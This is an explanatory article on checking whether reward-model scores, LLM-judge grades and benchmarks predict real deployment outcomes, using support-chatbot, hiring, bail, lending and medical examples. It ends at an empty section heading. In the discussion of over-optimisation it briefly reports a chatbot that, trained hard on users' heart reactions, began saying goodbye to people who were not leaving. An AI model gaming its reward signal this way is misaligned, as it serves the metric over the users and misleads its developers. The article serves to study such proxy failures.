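# Validating reward models and AI capability measures against deployment outcomes

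## What is being checked, and against what

Companies that build AI systems rely largely on scores to decide what to train and what to release. A score may be a prediction of which answer people would prefer, a grade that one language model gives another's work, or the share of test problems a system solves. Validating a score means checking whether better scores go with better results once people use the system. Those results become visible only after the company has made the decision the score was meant to inform.

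Suppose an engineer at a bank rewrites the prompt for a support chatbot, the standing instructions that the language model receives before each conversation. The team runs the old and new prompts on the same few hundred stored questions, and an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade another system's outputs) marks whether each reply solves the customer's problem within company policy. The pass rate rises from 63% to 65%, and the team wants to know whether more customers will now have their problem solved. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, works through a nearly identical case. It counts a problem as solved only if no human agent takes over and the customer does not come back within seven days, neither of which the judge can check from the text of a reply.

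The two-point rise is the new prompt's *offline effect*, the change a modification makes to the score. The *online effect* is the change it makes to the outcome among live customers. The team wants to know the online effect but knows only the offline one. It can release the prompt, drop it, or run a live experiment to measure the online effect.

### Scores that stand in for results

Many teams score outputs with a *reward model*, a model trained on human judgments or user reactions to score an AI system's outputs. The usual recipe starts from pairs. Annotators read two replies to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a number r, and training adjusts those numbers until the Bradley-Terry formula assigns high probability to the choices the annotators made:

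P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

A pairwise reward model's prediction of which reply annotators will prefer depends only on the difference between the two scores. A reply that scores one point higher than the other should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher about 88%, but a score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own. If annotators only compare replies to the same question, the data also do not determine how scores for one question relate to scores for another. The model can therefore rank the better of two bad replies higher without indicating that both are bad.

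Reward models can also be trained on user reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta on the heart emoji, or "Love" reaction, that users can add to a chatbot's message. Each training example held up to ten turns of conversation, the latest reply, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the user left a heart. The training loss (binary cross-entropy) is larger the less probability the model gave to what the user did, so the model learns to estimate the probability of a heart rather than only rank replies. Users leave hearts on about 0.1% of messages, and the team raised the share to 10% in the million training examples.

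Attempts to predict users' ratings predate the current chatbots. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes a linear regression that used 23 features of a conversation, such as the length of the user's last utterance, to predict the score that Amazon Alexa users gave the whole conversation. It was based on 4,340 dialogues, all of which users had rated, and according to a footnote, leaving out unrated dialogues biases the model significantly.

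Han and colleagues describe two uses for a reward model. During training, it scores replies from the *policy*, the AI system being trained, and the training procedure shifts the policy towards replies that score well. Before release, the team can use the same model as a test, scoring each candidate policy on a fixed set of prompts and holding back any that it predicts would lower the rate of hearts. A team that uses the same score for both training and release decisions has not run an independent check. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and the metrics researchers use to monitor text quality serve the same purpose under different names, and finds that fewer than 10% of citations cross between the two fields.

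A *capability proxy* is a measurement, such as a benchmark score, that stands in for how well a system will do real work. It usually measures a whole system on a fixed set of tasks with checkable answers. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) imagine a firm deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that the assistant passes 89% of test problems and that tickets close 32% faster. Neither number measures the effect on code security or on junior engineers' skills a year later. Mondal and Bhardwaj collect 28 documented cases in which good scores did not match real usefulness, and conclude that the gap is systematic. The cases are good evidence of how proxies fail, but because all of them are failures, they are rather poor evidence of how often proxies fail.

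From here on, *proxy* means any reward model score, capability measure or automated judge's score that someone uses in place of the deployment outcome.

### Outcomes, near and far

A *deployment outcome* is what a team measures after release with real users or real work, such as cases resolved, code merged or patients correctly advised. Even a support chatbot has several possible outcome measures, and one can improve while another gets worse. Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe those used at the digital bank Nubank. Customer satisfaction (CSAT) comes from a survey after the conversation. The transactional net promoter score is based on asking customers, right after the contact, how likely they are to recommend the service. The self-service rate is the share of support needs met without a human agent. Gupta and colleagues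 point out that a team can usually raise the chatbot's satisfaction ratings by accepting a lower self-service rate and handing the hard cases and angry customers to human agents.

A live experiment on another support system gives an idea of how much the choice matters. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) compared a newly trained agent with an older scripted bot in a referral programme, on roughly 17,500 conversations each. They tracked "automation", the share of conversations closed without a human operator, and warned that a closed conversation may not be resolved.

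| Outcome | Scripted bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer back within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Customer back within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Customer back within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Mean satisfaction (CSAT) | 4.45 | 4.38 |

The new agent leads by 17.5 points on automation, but its lead on repeat contact is only 5.2 points at two days and 2.9 at five. It scores slightly lower on satisfaction, though the difference was not statistically significant and only about one conversation in ten received a rating. If the first and fourth rows are shares of the same conversations, then in at least a fifth of the new agent's conversations, no operator was involved but the customer came back within the week, for whatever reason. Someone who validated a judge against automation alone would therefore get a more favorable picture than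 someone who used five-day repeat contact.

Many outcomes are themselves proxies for later ones. Meta cares about hearts because it wants people to keep using the product. Han and colleagues checked the link with a regression: a rise of ten percentage points in the share of a new user's first-day messages that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. They controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but cheerful people may be more likely both to tap hearts and to come back, so the result does not show that earning more hearts would keep more users. They also caution that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. In general, the outcomes closest to a single reply are the easiest to predict from it, but they usually matter least.

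Mondal and Bhardwaj use the most distant outcome. They define utility as the change in what a person can do, and they allow two baselines for that change. Comparing an engineer using the assistant with the same engineer working unaided today measures assistance. Comparing the engineer's ability after months of use with their ability before measures learning, or the loss of it. A tool could do well on the first comparison and badly on the second. No statistical method can determine which outcome is right, so a team has to choose one before looking at how well the score predicts it. With five outcomes to choose from, a weak proxy will often match one by luck.

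### Five terms from statistics

*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the chatbot, it is high if past versions with higher judged scores also resolved more tickets.

*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks cases that succeed above cases that fail. A common measure is the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen resolved conversation has a higher score than a randomly chosen unresolved one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

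*Calibration* is how closely predicted rates of success match observed rates. When a well-calibrated judge rates conversations as 80% likely to end in a resolution, about 80% of them do.

*Randomisation* means that chance alone decides which customers get which prompt, so that the two groups differ, luck aside, only in the prompt.

An *A/B test* is a live experiment that randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a product. If half the bank's customers get the old prompt and half get the new one, the difference in resolution rates estimates the online effect.

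A score can do well on some of these and badly on others. *A/B Agent* (2026), a paper on a system that proposes changes for companies to A/B test, compares an LLM judge's marks for each proposal with the result of the live test. The mark for correctness had a correlation of 0.742 with the online results and an AUC of 0.882 for separating proposals that helped from proposals that hurt. The overall mark had a lower correlation (0.668) but almost the same AUC (0.870). These figures are respectable, but they don't measure calibration, so a team could not use them to predict how large a gain to expect.

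Meta's heart predictor was trained on data with 10% hearts, so unless someone rescales its output, it will put the average chance of a heart near 10%, about a hundred times too high. It can still rank replies well, so the error hardly matters for choosing between two versions, but it would make forecasts of how many hearts a release will bring useless.

An A/B test measures the outcome well for one change, but it does not validate the score. It adds only one point to the graph of offline effects against online effects, which is not enough to determine the slope.

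### Four claims that sound alike

A team that reports validating its score may mean any of four things, which Schultzberg distinguishes by the unit of comparison.

| Claim | Unit | Evidence needed, for the support chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The score agrees with human labels | One reply | People label a sample of replies, and the team compares their labels with the judge's verdicts |
| The score ranks whole systems correctly | One system | Several different chatbots, each with a score and an independent assessment |
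| The score carries the treatment's effect within one trial | One customer or conversation | An A/B test in which every conversation has both a score and an outcome |
| Changes in the score predict changes in the outcome | One change to the product | A record of many past changes, each with an offline and an online effect |

Agreement on single replies is the easiest claim to test and the one teams most often have in mind. At Nubank, for example, Gupta and colleagues had three analysts label conversations and took the majority vote. On whether the agent had verified the customer's input, a judge with a hand-written prompt matched the analysts 69% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 78%. Automatically rewriting the prompt raised agreement to 89%, though this criterion had only 90 labelled examples.

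The labels can be wrong too. Stoianov and colleagues compared their judge of unsupported claims with human reviewers on 1,025 answers and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.378, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then checked all 291 disagreements by hand. In 70 cases the reviewers had flagged currency symbols that the labelling software had garbled, and in 40 the judge had correctly flagged an omission that the reviewers missed. Correcting those labels raised kappa to 0.619 without any change to the judge. But the audit also found 103 substantive errors that the judge had missed, so the labels were only partly responsible for the low initial kappa.

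Ranking whole systems is an easier test, because systems often differ by a lot. Stoianov and colleagues had four language models judge two versions of their agent, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. The harshest judge flagged 14.5% and 9.5% of their answers, respectively, and the most lenient flagged 4.5% and 1.5%. All four judges ranked the versions in the same order, as did human experts who reviewed live conversations. This agreement is reassuring about which version makes fewer errors, but it is weaker support for trusting any of these judges to compare two prompts that differ by a sentence.

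The claim about a single trial holds if, among conversations with the same score, knowing which prompt the customer got does not help predict whether the ticket was resolved. Suppose the new prompt also makes replies slower, and some customers give up waiting. Then two conversations with equally good text have different chances of being resolved depending on the prompt, and the score misses part of the prompt's effect. Schultzberg points out that the usual offline set-up cannot test for this, because the judge scores replies to stored questions while the outcomes come from live customers, so no conversation has both a score and an outcome. A team would have to score the live conversations as well.

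A release decision requires the last claim, which medical statisticians call *trial-level surrogacy*. The bank needs to know whether past prompt changes that raised the judged score also raised resolutions, and by how much. One past change is not enough, because its result may be peculiar to that case. The past changes must also be of the same kind as the next one, since a history of model swaps may be a poor guide to a prompt edit. Real records are short. Han and colleagues had ten model versions to compare and Gupta and colleagues had eleven, baseline included, while Schultzberg's worked example assumes a record of 200.

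Evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for another. Schultzberg proves this for the last two claims, showing that either can hold without the other. In a practical example, Stoianov and colleagues calibrated a judge of answer style and content against majority human votes on 1,500 pairs of answers. On new conversations, the judge picked one trained variant over another in 74.2% of the votes that were not ties. With live customers, however, that variant closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, while the other closed 84.4%. Calibration against human choices was therefore not enough to ensure that the judge picked the variant that did better on this measure, though one pair of systems does not show that its preferences generally run opposite to deployment results.

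Even a long record of paired effects can mislead, for several reasons. A *confounder*, a third factor such as release date, can affect both score and outcome, as when newer models score higher and also arrive with better tools. *Selection effects* arise because the team sees outcomes only for versions or cases that someone picked, often using the score itself. The score and the measured outcome can share an error, for instance when the same LLM judge helps produce both. *Over-optimisation* occurs when training pushes a proxy past the point where it tracks what it stood for, as when the version of Meta's chatbot trained hardest on heart reactions began saying goodbye to people who were not leaving. A team that releases changes based on the score alone stops collecting the outcomes that would show whether the score still predicts them. And a relation learned in one setting may fail to *transport*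 to another, such as a new product, customer group or model.

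## How confounding, selection and shared error distort the comparison

Suppose the bank with the support chatbot has kept records for three years and plots each system's judged score against the share of problems it resolved. Confounding and shared error usually raise the correlation, which makes the score look more predictive than it is, while selection usually lowers it. The bank has no reason to expect these errors to cancel, so it has to deal with each one separately.

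### Confounding: newer models come with better products

The bank tried 20 language models over those three years, and the newer ones scored higher. In the same period, engineers connected the chatbot to account records and staff rewrote its help pages. Both changes would have raised the resolution rate with any model. Because the score and the resolution rate both rise with release date, they would correlate even if the score were unrelated to a model's ability to resolve problems.

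*Partial correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together with a third held fixed. The bank fits a straight line that predicts score from release date and notes how far each model lies above or below it. It does the same for the resolution rate. The partial correlation is the correlation between those two sets of leftovers. Three ordinary correlations are enough to compute it. With S for score, Y for outcome and T for release date:

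r(S,Y given T) = (r(S,Y) − r(S,T) × r(Y,T)) / √((1 − r(S,T)²) × (1 − r(Y,T)²))

If score and outcome correlate at 0.80, and each correlates with release date at 0.85, date alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 between them. The partial correlation, which controls for date, is (0.80 − 0.7225) / (1 − 0.7225) ≈ 0.28. The score accounts for 64% of the variation in outcomes in the raw data, but only about 8% of the variation that date doesn't explain.

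The 0.28 is uncertain. If the two correlations with date were both 0.80 instead of 0.85, it would be 0.44, and if they were both 0.90, it would be slightly negative. With 20 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.20 to 0.65. The bank can therefore infer very little from the 0.80 correlation about which of two models released in the same month will resolve more problems.

Release date is also only a proxy for the things that changed. Adjusting for it misses differences between models released on the same day, which may have received very different amounts of engineering. The adjustment can also make a real relation look weaker, because models of the same age differ less in real ability while the noise in their scores stays the same.

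The bank can better keep product changes over time from distorting the comparison by running an old model and a new one in today's product, with the same tools and help pages, and assigning customers to them at random. Testing several such pairs would show whether bigger gaps in score go with bigger gaps in resolution. If the bank can't run old models again, it can at least limit the comparison to models that served customers while the product stayed the same.

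Courts have a similar problem with algorithms that estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention in New Jersey after the state began using such an algorithm in 2017. They warn that these tools are often introduced alongside wider reforms of prosecution, which makes it hard to tell how much of a fall the tool caused.

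### Selection: rejected systems have no outcomes

If the bank releases only systems that pass the judge's test, it never learns how the others would have done. Its plot then covers a narrow band of high scores, and the correlation inside that band is lower than the correlation among all candidates. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. When the score itself decides what gets released, the restriction is direct, and the formula is:

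r′ = r × u / √(1 + (u² − 1) × r²)

Here r is the correlation among all candidates, r′ is the correlation among the released ones, and u is the standard deviation of scores among the released systems divided by that among all candidates. If scores are normally distributed and the bank releases the top quarter, u is about 0.5. With u = 0.5 and a true correlation of r = 0.60, r′ = 0.30 / √0.73, or about 0.35.

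The correlation falls because selection reduces the variation in scores but not the variation from other causes. Suppose scores have a spread of 10 points, each point of score adds 0.3 points to the resolution rate, and everything unrelated to the score adds variation with a spread of 4 points. Among all candidates, the score contributes a spread of 3 points, the total spread is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the correlation is 3/5 = 0.60. If selection halves the spread of scores, the score contributes only 1.5 points, while the unrelated variation stays at 4. The total spread is then 4.27 and the correlation is 0.35.

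One point of score still corresponds to 0.3 points of resolution, so a team should report this slope alongside the correlation. Selection leaves the slope undistorted only if the relation is a straight line and systems were chosen on score alone. A useful release test would be expected to produce a weak correlation among released systems, so a weak correlation is poor grounds for scrapping the test.

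### Why the textbook correction often overcorrects

The formula also works in reverse, so a team that observes 0.35 and knows that selection halved the spread can recover the 0.60. Personnel psychologists have long used this correction, because employers see job performance only for the people they hired. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that routine use of the correction has made hiring tests look considerably better than they are.

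The correction requires the spread of scores among all applicants, which most studies lack. Researchers pooling many studies would calculate the ratio of spreads from the few that had this figure and apply that ratio to the rest. Those few had tested applicants, whom employers may have hired based on the test. Most of the others had tested existing employees, whom employers had hired on some other basis, such as an interview, so selection restricted the test scores only indirectly. If selection shrinks the spread of interview marks to a fraction u of its original value, and the test correlates with those marks at r, the spread of test scores shrinks only to √(1 − r² × (1 − u²)) of its original value. At a correlation of 0.5, halving the spread of interview marks leaves 90% of the spread in test scores. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation much above 0.50 between different kinds of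 hiring method, so they put the proper correction for such studies between zero and 10%.

In practice, researchers applied much larger corrections. One European analysis of ability tests had the ratio for only 20 of its 120 studies, but it corrected all of them for range restriction and unreliable performance ratings. This raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies had tested existing employees. Sackett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for many kinds of test and lowered most of the average correlations by 0.10 to 0.20.

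Estimating range restriction from the share of candidates selected doesn't work well either. Across 174 American colleges, which accepted 62% of applicants on average, the formula based on acceptance rates would imply that applicants' SAT scores varied 1.54 times as much as enrolled students' scores. The actual ratio was 1.2, because colleges also consider things other than SAT scores and some accepted students turn them down.

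Sackett and colleagues prefer no correction to one based on a borrowed ratio, because they think a small underestimate does less harm than a large overestimate. In a later reply to critics, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, they endorse correction when researchers have the necessary information.

An AI team can get that information with little extra work by saving the scores of every candidate it rejects. It also needs to record what it selected on. If the bank chose its systems on price, correcting 0.35 to 0.60 would be badly wrong, and the most it could claim would be about 0.39. But the correction is only this small when the release test and the score being validated measure fairly different things, and two benchmarks can be strongly correlated. If the bank had released systems on one benchmark and now wanted to validate another that correlates with it at 0.9, halving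 the spread of the first would leave only 63% of the spread in the second, enough of a reduction for the correction to matter.

### When selection reverses the relation

Most companies weigh a score together with other merits when choosing which systems to release, and this can reverse the correlation between score and outcome as well as weaken it. Suppose the bank has 16 candidate systems, one for every combination of a judged score from 1 to 4 and a mark from 1 to 4 that its support staff give after trying the system. The score and the mark are therefore unrelated. The resolution rate with customers is 60% plus one percentage point for each point of score and three for each point of the staff's mark. The bank releases the six systems whose score and mark total at least 6.

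| Judged score | Average resolution rate, all 16 candidates | Average resolution rate, the six released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% | none released |
| 2 | 69.5% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 70.5% | 73.5% |
| 4 | 71.5% | 73.0% |

A higher score goes with a better outcome among all candidates, but with a worse one among the released systems. The only released system with a score of 2 had the top mark from staff, while systems with a score of 4 could be released with a mark of 2. The score looks harmful because low-scoring systems needed some other strength to be released. This is *Berkson's paradox*, in which selecting on a sum creates a negative relation between its parts, even if they had none before.

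Selecting on a sum tends to lower the correlation but does not always reverse it. In this example, the correlation reversed because the bank gave the staff's mark and the score equal weight, although the mark mattered three times as much to customers. If the bank had given the mark three times the weight and again released the best six systems, higher scores would still have gone with better outcomes. Evaluators can correct for this by recording the other merits and holding them fixed. Among the three released systems with a mark of 4, resolution rises from 74% to 76% as the score rises from 2 to 4, which is the score's true effect.

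### Selective labels and contraction

Outcomes can be missing for individual cases in the same way as for whole systems. A court learns whether a defendant would have skipped the hearing only if the judge released that defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as its main example of data in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. The bank has the same problem if supervisors decide which conversations the chatbot keeps and send the rest to human agents. It wants to know whether a score could improve those decisions, but it has no record of how the chatbot would have done on the conversations sent to agents.

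Filling in the missing outcomes from similar conversations that the chatbot kept fails if supervisors had reasons that nobody recorded. A supervisor may have moved a call because the customer sounded distraught. If the record looks like those of many calls that the chatbot handled well, the filled-in outcome will be too optimistic. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the usual statistical adjustments often fail even when there are no unrecorded factors. For example, if every supervisor always takes fraud disputes away from the chatbot, there are no fraud disputes with outcomes to learn from, and reweighting the other conversations cannot supply them.

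Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called *contraction*, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose conversations are assigned to supervisors at random, so their caseloads are comparable. Anna lets the chatbot keep 90 of every 100, and it fails on 18 of them. Ben lets it keep 70, and it fails on 12. To test the score against Ben, the bank starts with Anna's 90 conversations and removes the 20 that the score rates as most likely to fail. It already knows the outcomes of the remaining 70, so it doesn't have to guess any. If 9 of them were failures, the score did better than Ben, who had 12 failures among the same number of conversations.

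The method only works up to the share of conversations kept by the most lenient decision-maker, so it can't estimate what would happen if the chatbot kept 95 in 100. It also assumes that the score would have turned away the same ten conversations that Anna did. If the score alone would have kept four of those ten instead of four of the 70, and one of the four it replaced was a failure, its true failure count could be anywhere from 8 to 12, and at 12 it would have no advantage over Ben.

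Unrecorded reasons make this more likely. If Anna removed callers who sounded distraught, her screening makes the score look better than it is. The bank has tested the score together with Anna's judgment, so it will get worse results than it expects if it uses the score alone. Contraction avoids the error of filling in missing outcomes, but unrecorded reasons can still distort the comparison.

A comparison between decision-makers can also go wrong when they differ in accuracy as well as leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, a paper about research that exploits differences between judges, gives an example in which each judge hears 1,000 cases, 600 involving negligent people and 400 involving careful ones. The first judge clears 410 people, of whom 30 were negligent and 380 careful. The third judge is more lenient and clears 490, but 270 of them were negligent and only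 220 careful.

With these numbers, contraction would start from the more lenient third judge. Using a perfect score, it would remove 80 negligent people from the 490 that judge cleared, to match the first judge's 410. That would leave 190 negligent people, compared with only 30 among those the first judge cleared. The perfect score would therefore look six times worse than a judge who makes mistakes, because it was applied only to people whom an inaccurate judge had already cleared.

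### Bounds for the cases nobody saw

When some outcomes are unknown, it is safer to report a range. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues using his experience with a small-loans company. The company could check whether borrowers had repaid loans that officers approved and the AI would have declined, but it had no repayment records for applicants whom officers declined and the AI would have approved.

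Suppose 10 of every 100 applicants fall into that second group, and that turning away a good borrower counts the same as lending to a bad one. If all ten would have defaulted, the AI makes ten more errors on them than the officers. If all ten would have repaid, it makes ten fewer. The difference between the AI's errors and the officers' could therefore fall anywhere in a range 20 errors wide per 100 applicants, however large the data set. In general, the width of the range per applicant is the share of applicants in the second group times (1 + w), where w is the weight given to turning away a good borrower relative to lending to a bad one.

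A randomised trial of two groups of loan officers can narrow the range. Suppose the AI would approve 60 of every 100 applicants in each group. Among those 60, strict officers approved 45, of whom 42 repaid and 3 defaulted, and lenient officers approved 50, of whom 40 repaid and 10 defaulted. The lenient officers' results alone leave 10 outcomes unknown. Combining the two groups' results leaves only 8 in doubt, because at least 42 of the 60 would repay and at least 10 would default. As D'Amour points out, this gives a tighter range than comparing the AI only with the most lenient officers, which Lakkaraju and colleagues had suggested.

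If humans make the final decision in both arms of the trial, the difference in errors can be calculated exactly. Suppose officers with AI advice approve 75 applicants in 100, of whom 8 default, and officers without it approve 70, of whom 7 default. The advised officers made one more bad loan but also approved four more people who repaid. Because random assignment gave both groups about the same number of good applicants, the advised officers must have turned away four fewer of them. They therefore made three fewer errors per 100 applicants, even though nobody knows which declined applicants would have repaid. This assumes that an applicant's repayment depends only on whether they got the loan, not on how the officer reached the decision.

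None of this recovers the outcomes of cases that every decision-maker would refuse. For those, a team would have to approve some at random.

### Shared error: the same customers on both sides

An A/B test removes confounding, but it can introduce a different false relation when a team uses it to validate a score. Suppose that, by luck, the group with the new chatbot contains slightly more friendly customers. They tap more hearts and they also stay longer. The test will overstate the effect on hearts and the effect on retention together, and if this happens with varying luck in many tests, the two measured effects will correlate. For an archive of past experiments:

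covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors

Suppose the true effects on hearts and retention in an archive of tests are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1 point. Sampling error adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to each, and the errors correlate at 0.5 because friendly customers both give hearts and stay. The errors then have a covariance of 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2, and each measured effect has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. The measured correlation is 2/5 = 0.40, although the true one is zero. A positive correlation would appear even if both groups in every test had received an identical product.

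The remedy is to split each experiment's customers at random into two halves and measure the effect on hearts in one half and the effect on retention in the other. A chance surplus of friendly customers in one half is unrelated to the mix of customers in the other, so the errors in the two estimates are no longer correlated. However, each estimate is then based on half as many people.

Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, measured how much this matters using 262 past experiments at the online retailer Zalando, with a median of 2.25 million customers in each arm. The outcome was profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it, and there were 69 candidate proxies. On half of the experiments, Provenzano ranked the proxies by how closely their effects followed the effects on profit. On the other half, Provenzano used each proxy to decide which changes to ship, based on whether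 its effect was statistically significant, and scored the proxy by the average measured profit effect of those decisions. Provenzano then evaluated each ranking method by the Spearman correlation (a correlation between ranks) between its ranking of the proxies and their scores.

The uncorrected ranking had a reward of 0.562 when the same customers supplied both the decision and the profit figure, and 0.249 when different customers supplied them. The shared sample had therefore inflated the reward by a factor of 2.26. Across the ranking methods that measure agreement with profit, using the same customers added an average of 0.283 to the correlation.

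In the same study, Provenzano isolated the cause with a simulation in which every true effect was zero, so no decision could earn anything. With the same customers on both sides, the median candidate's decisions still appeared to earn 0.83 standard errors of profit, and all 69 candidates appeared to earn something. With separate customers, the median was 0.0008. The difference arises because a proxy reaches significance partly through luck, and some of that luck also shows up in the profit from the same customers.

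Statisticians at Netflix, Google and Booking have developed another remedy that estimates the shared error and subtracts it. This gives a better estimate of how strongly a proxy's true effects follow the outcome's, but it can make it harder to pick the best proxy. In Provenzano's example, proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the outcome and proxy B has 0.8. Shared error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, so the totals are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the shared error shrinks the gap to 0.2, but the uncertainty from having a limited number of experiments is as large as before. A team would therefore need 16 times as many experiments to rank A first as reliably as it did without the correction.

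Leaving shared error in helps with choosing a proxy only if proxies with more shared error also tend to be the better ones. In the Zalando archive they did, with a rank correlation of about 0.65. On held-out experiments, the two most aggressive corrections led to rewards of about 0.125, half the 0.249 obtained without correction, though none of the individual differences was statistically significant. Other archives may well differ. For example, customers who click more can also buy more, even when a misleading headline raises clicks and lowers purchases. Shared error would then favor clicks as a proxy even though they move in the opposite direction from purchases when the headline changes. I would therefore treat choosing a proxy and estimating how much a higher score improves the outcome as separate jobs. Leaving shared error in may help with the first, but the second requires removing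 it.

Provenzano's list of candidates also had a small Berkson problem. Twenty of the 69 candidates made the list partly because they had a high raw correlation with profit, which is the sum of true agreement and shared error. Among candidates chosen for a high sum, true agreement tends to be lower when shared error is higher. Provenzano therefore repeated the analysis on the 49 candidates defined beforehand. The rank correlation between shared error and true agreement changed little, from 0.69 for all 69 candidates to 0.63.

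### Shared error: the same text on both sides

A score and the label used to validate it can also be computed from the same text. Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, examined a score meant to flag prompts that one language model refuses to answer and another does not. The score compares the wording of the first 50 characters of the two replies. It had an AUC of 0.985 against a label based on refusal keywords in those same 50 characters, but only 0.592 against a judgment of refusal based on the complete replies.

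One prompt asked for the best way to steal a car. One model's response began by announcing a thinking process, and the other's began by saying that it could not provide instructions. The score was high because the openings differ, and the keyword rule labeled the pair a disagreement because only one opening contains a refusal keyword. But both models went on to refuse. Eleven of the 13 pairs that the rule flagged were like this. Weon and Kang use the case only as motivation, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a refusal and the finding did not hold up when they varied the refusal labels.

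The stronger evidence comes from an experiment on HotpotQA, a set of questions with known answers, that varied only how much of the reply the score and the label both used. At 50 characters, the score's AUC against the label was 0.184 higher than its AUC against correctness. From 120 characters onward, the gap was at most 0.045. The shortest excerpt gave the most impressive validation result, but at that length the score ranked replies by correctness no better than chance.

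To check whether shared wording explains the agreement between score and label, Weon and Kang keep the score unchanged and apply the same labelling rule only to the text that the score did not use. If the agreement largely disappears, shared wording is a plausible explanation. Applying the rule to the whole reply is not enough, because the whole reply includes the text the score used. Some agreement may remain because the start of a reply helps predict the rest, so they compare what remains with the agreement they would expect if correctness were the only link. Even then, the check can't tell whether leftover agreement comes from a label that measures the wrong thing or from an opening that predicts later wording.

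If the bank validated its judge against a second model that assesses from the same transcript whether the problem was solved, a confident closing sentence could lead both to count an unsolved problem as solved. A better check is whether the customer came back within seven days, which neither model can see. Outsiders can seldom run the text check on published work because it requires the full replies. Only three of the 11 outside cases that Weon and Kang examined could support it, and none of the studies they sampled on routing prompts between models had released the replies.

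## Methods from the validation of prognostic models in medicine

In medicine, a *prognostic model* predicts a patient's later outcome from what is known now. QRISK, for example, estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years from blood pressure, smoking and other factors. British guidelines tell doctors to consider statins, which lower cholesterol, for anyone whose risk is above 10%, according to *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*. An LLM judge makes a similar prediction when it estimates the chance that a chatbot's reply will fail the customer, so the bank can use the methods that statisticians use to check medical models.

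### Measuring accuracy on new patients

To validate a prognostic model, researchers apply it unchanged to patients whose data were not used to build it, preferably from another place or period, and compare the predicted risks with what happened. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate performance measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. ADNEX is diagnostic rather than prognostic, but the same measures apply to both kinds of model.

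For yes-or-no outcomes, the *c-statistic* is the same as the AUC. ADNEX had a c-statistic of 0.91. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change this, but doctors who followed the predictions would then advise every woman against the more extensive operation.

The *observed-to-expected ratio* (O:E) measures calibration on average. The predicted risks of the 894 women add up to about 353 malignant tumours. The actual number was 23% higher, which gives an O:E of 1.23, so ADNEX underestimated risk in this group.

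Two more calibration measures come from a regression of the outcome on the predicted risk, which Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, write in this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = γ + S × ln(q / (1 − q))

Here q is the predicted risk and p is the risk estimated from the new patients' outcomes. The *calibration slope*, S, should be 1. If S were 0.5 and γ were zero, patients with predicted risks of 10% and 90% would have actual risks of 25% and 75%, so the predictions would be too extreme. This often happens when developers fit a model too closely to their original data. The *calibration intercept*, which is the value of γ when S is fixed at 1, should be zero. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which is close to ideal, but an intercept of 0.81. That intercept multiplies the predicted odds by e^0.81, or about 2.25, which raises a predicted risk of 10%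 to 20%.

A doctor also needs to know whether decisions based on the model are better than decisions without it. *Net benefit* measures this by weighing correct treatments against unnecessary ones:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the risk above which doctors would choose the extensive operation. A threshold of 10% means they accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer they treat, so a false positive counts for one ninth as much as a true positive. ADNEX estimated a risk above 10% for 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not, which gives a net benefit of 0.44. Performing the extensive operation on every woman would give 0.43.

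The margin is small because nearly half of these women had cancer, so operating on everyone was already close to the best choice. ADNEX would spare 296 women an unnecessary operation and miss 20 cancers. If nine unnecessary operations count as much as one missed cancer, sparing 296 operations offsets about 33 missed cancers, so the net gain is equivalent to treating about 13 more cancers among 894 women. A c-statistic of 0.91 is excellent, but it doesn't measure how much doctors would gain by using the model. For the chatbot, t would depend on how many good replies staff are willing to review to catch a bad one.

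### When a prediction changes the outcome

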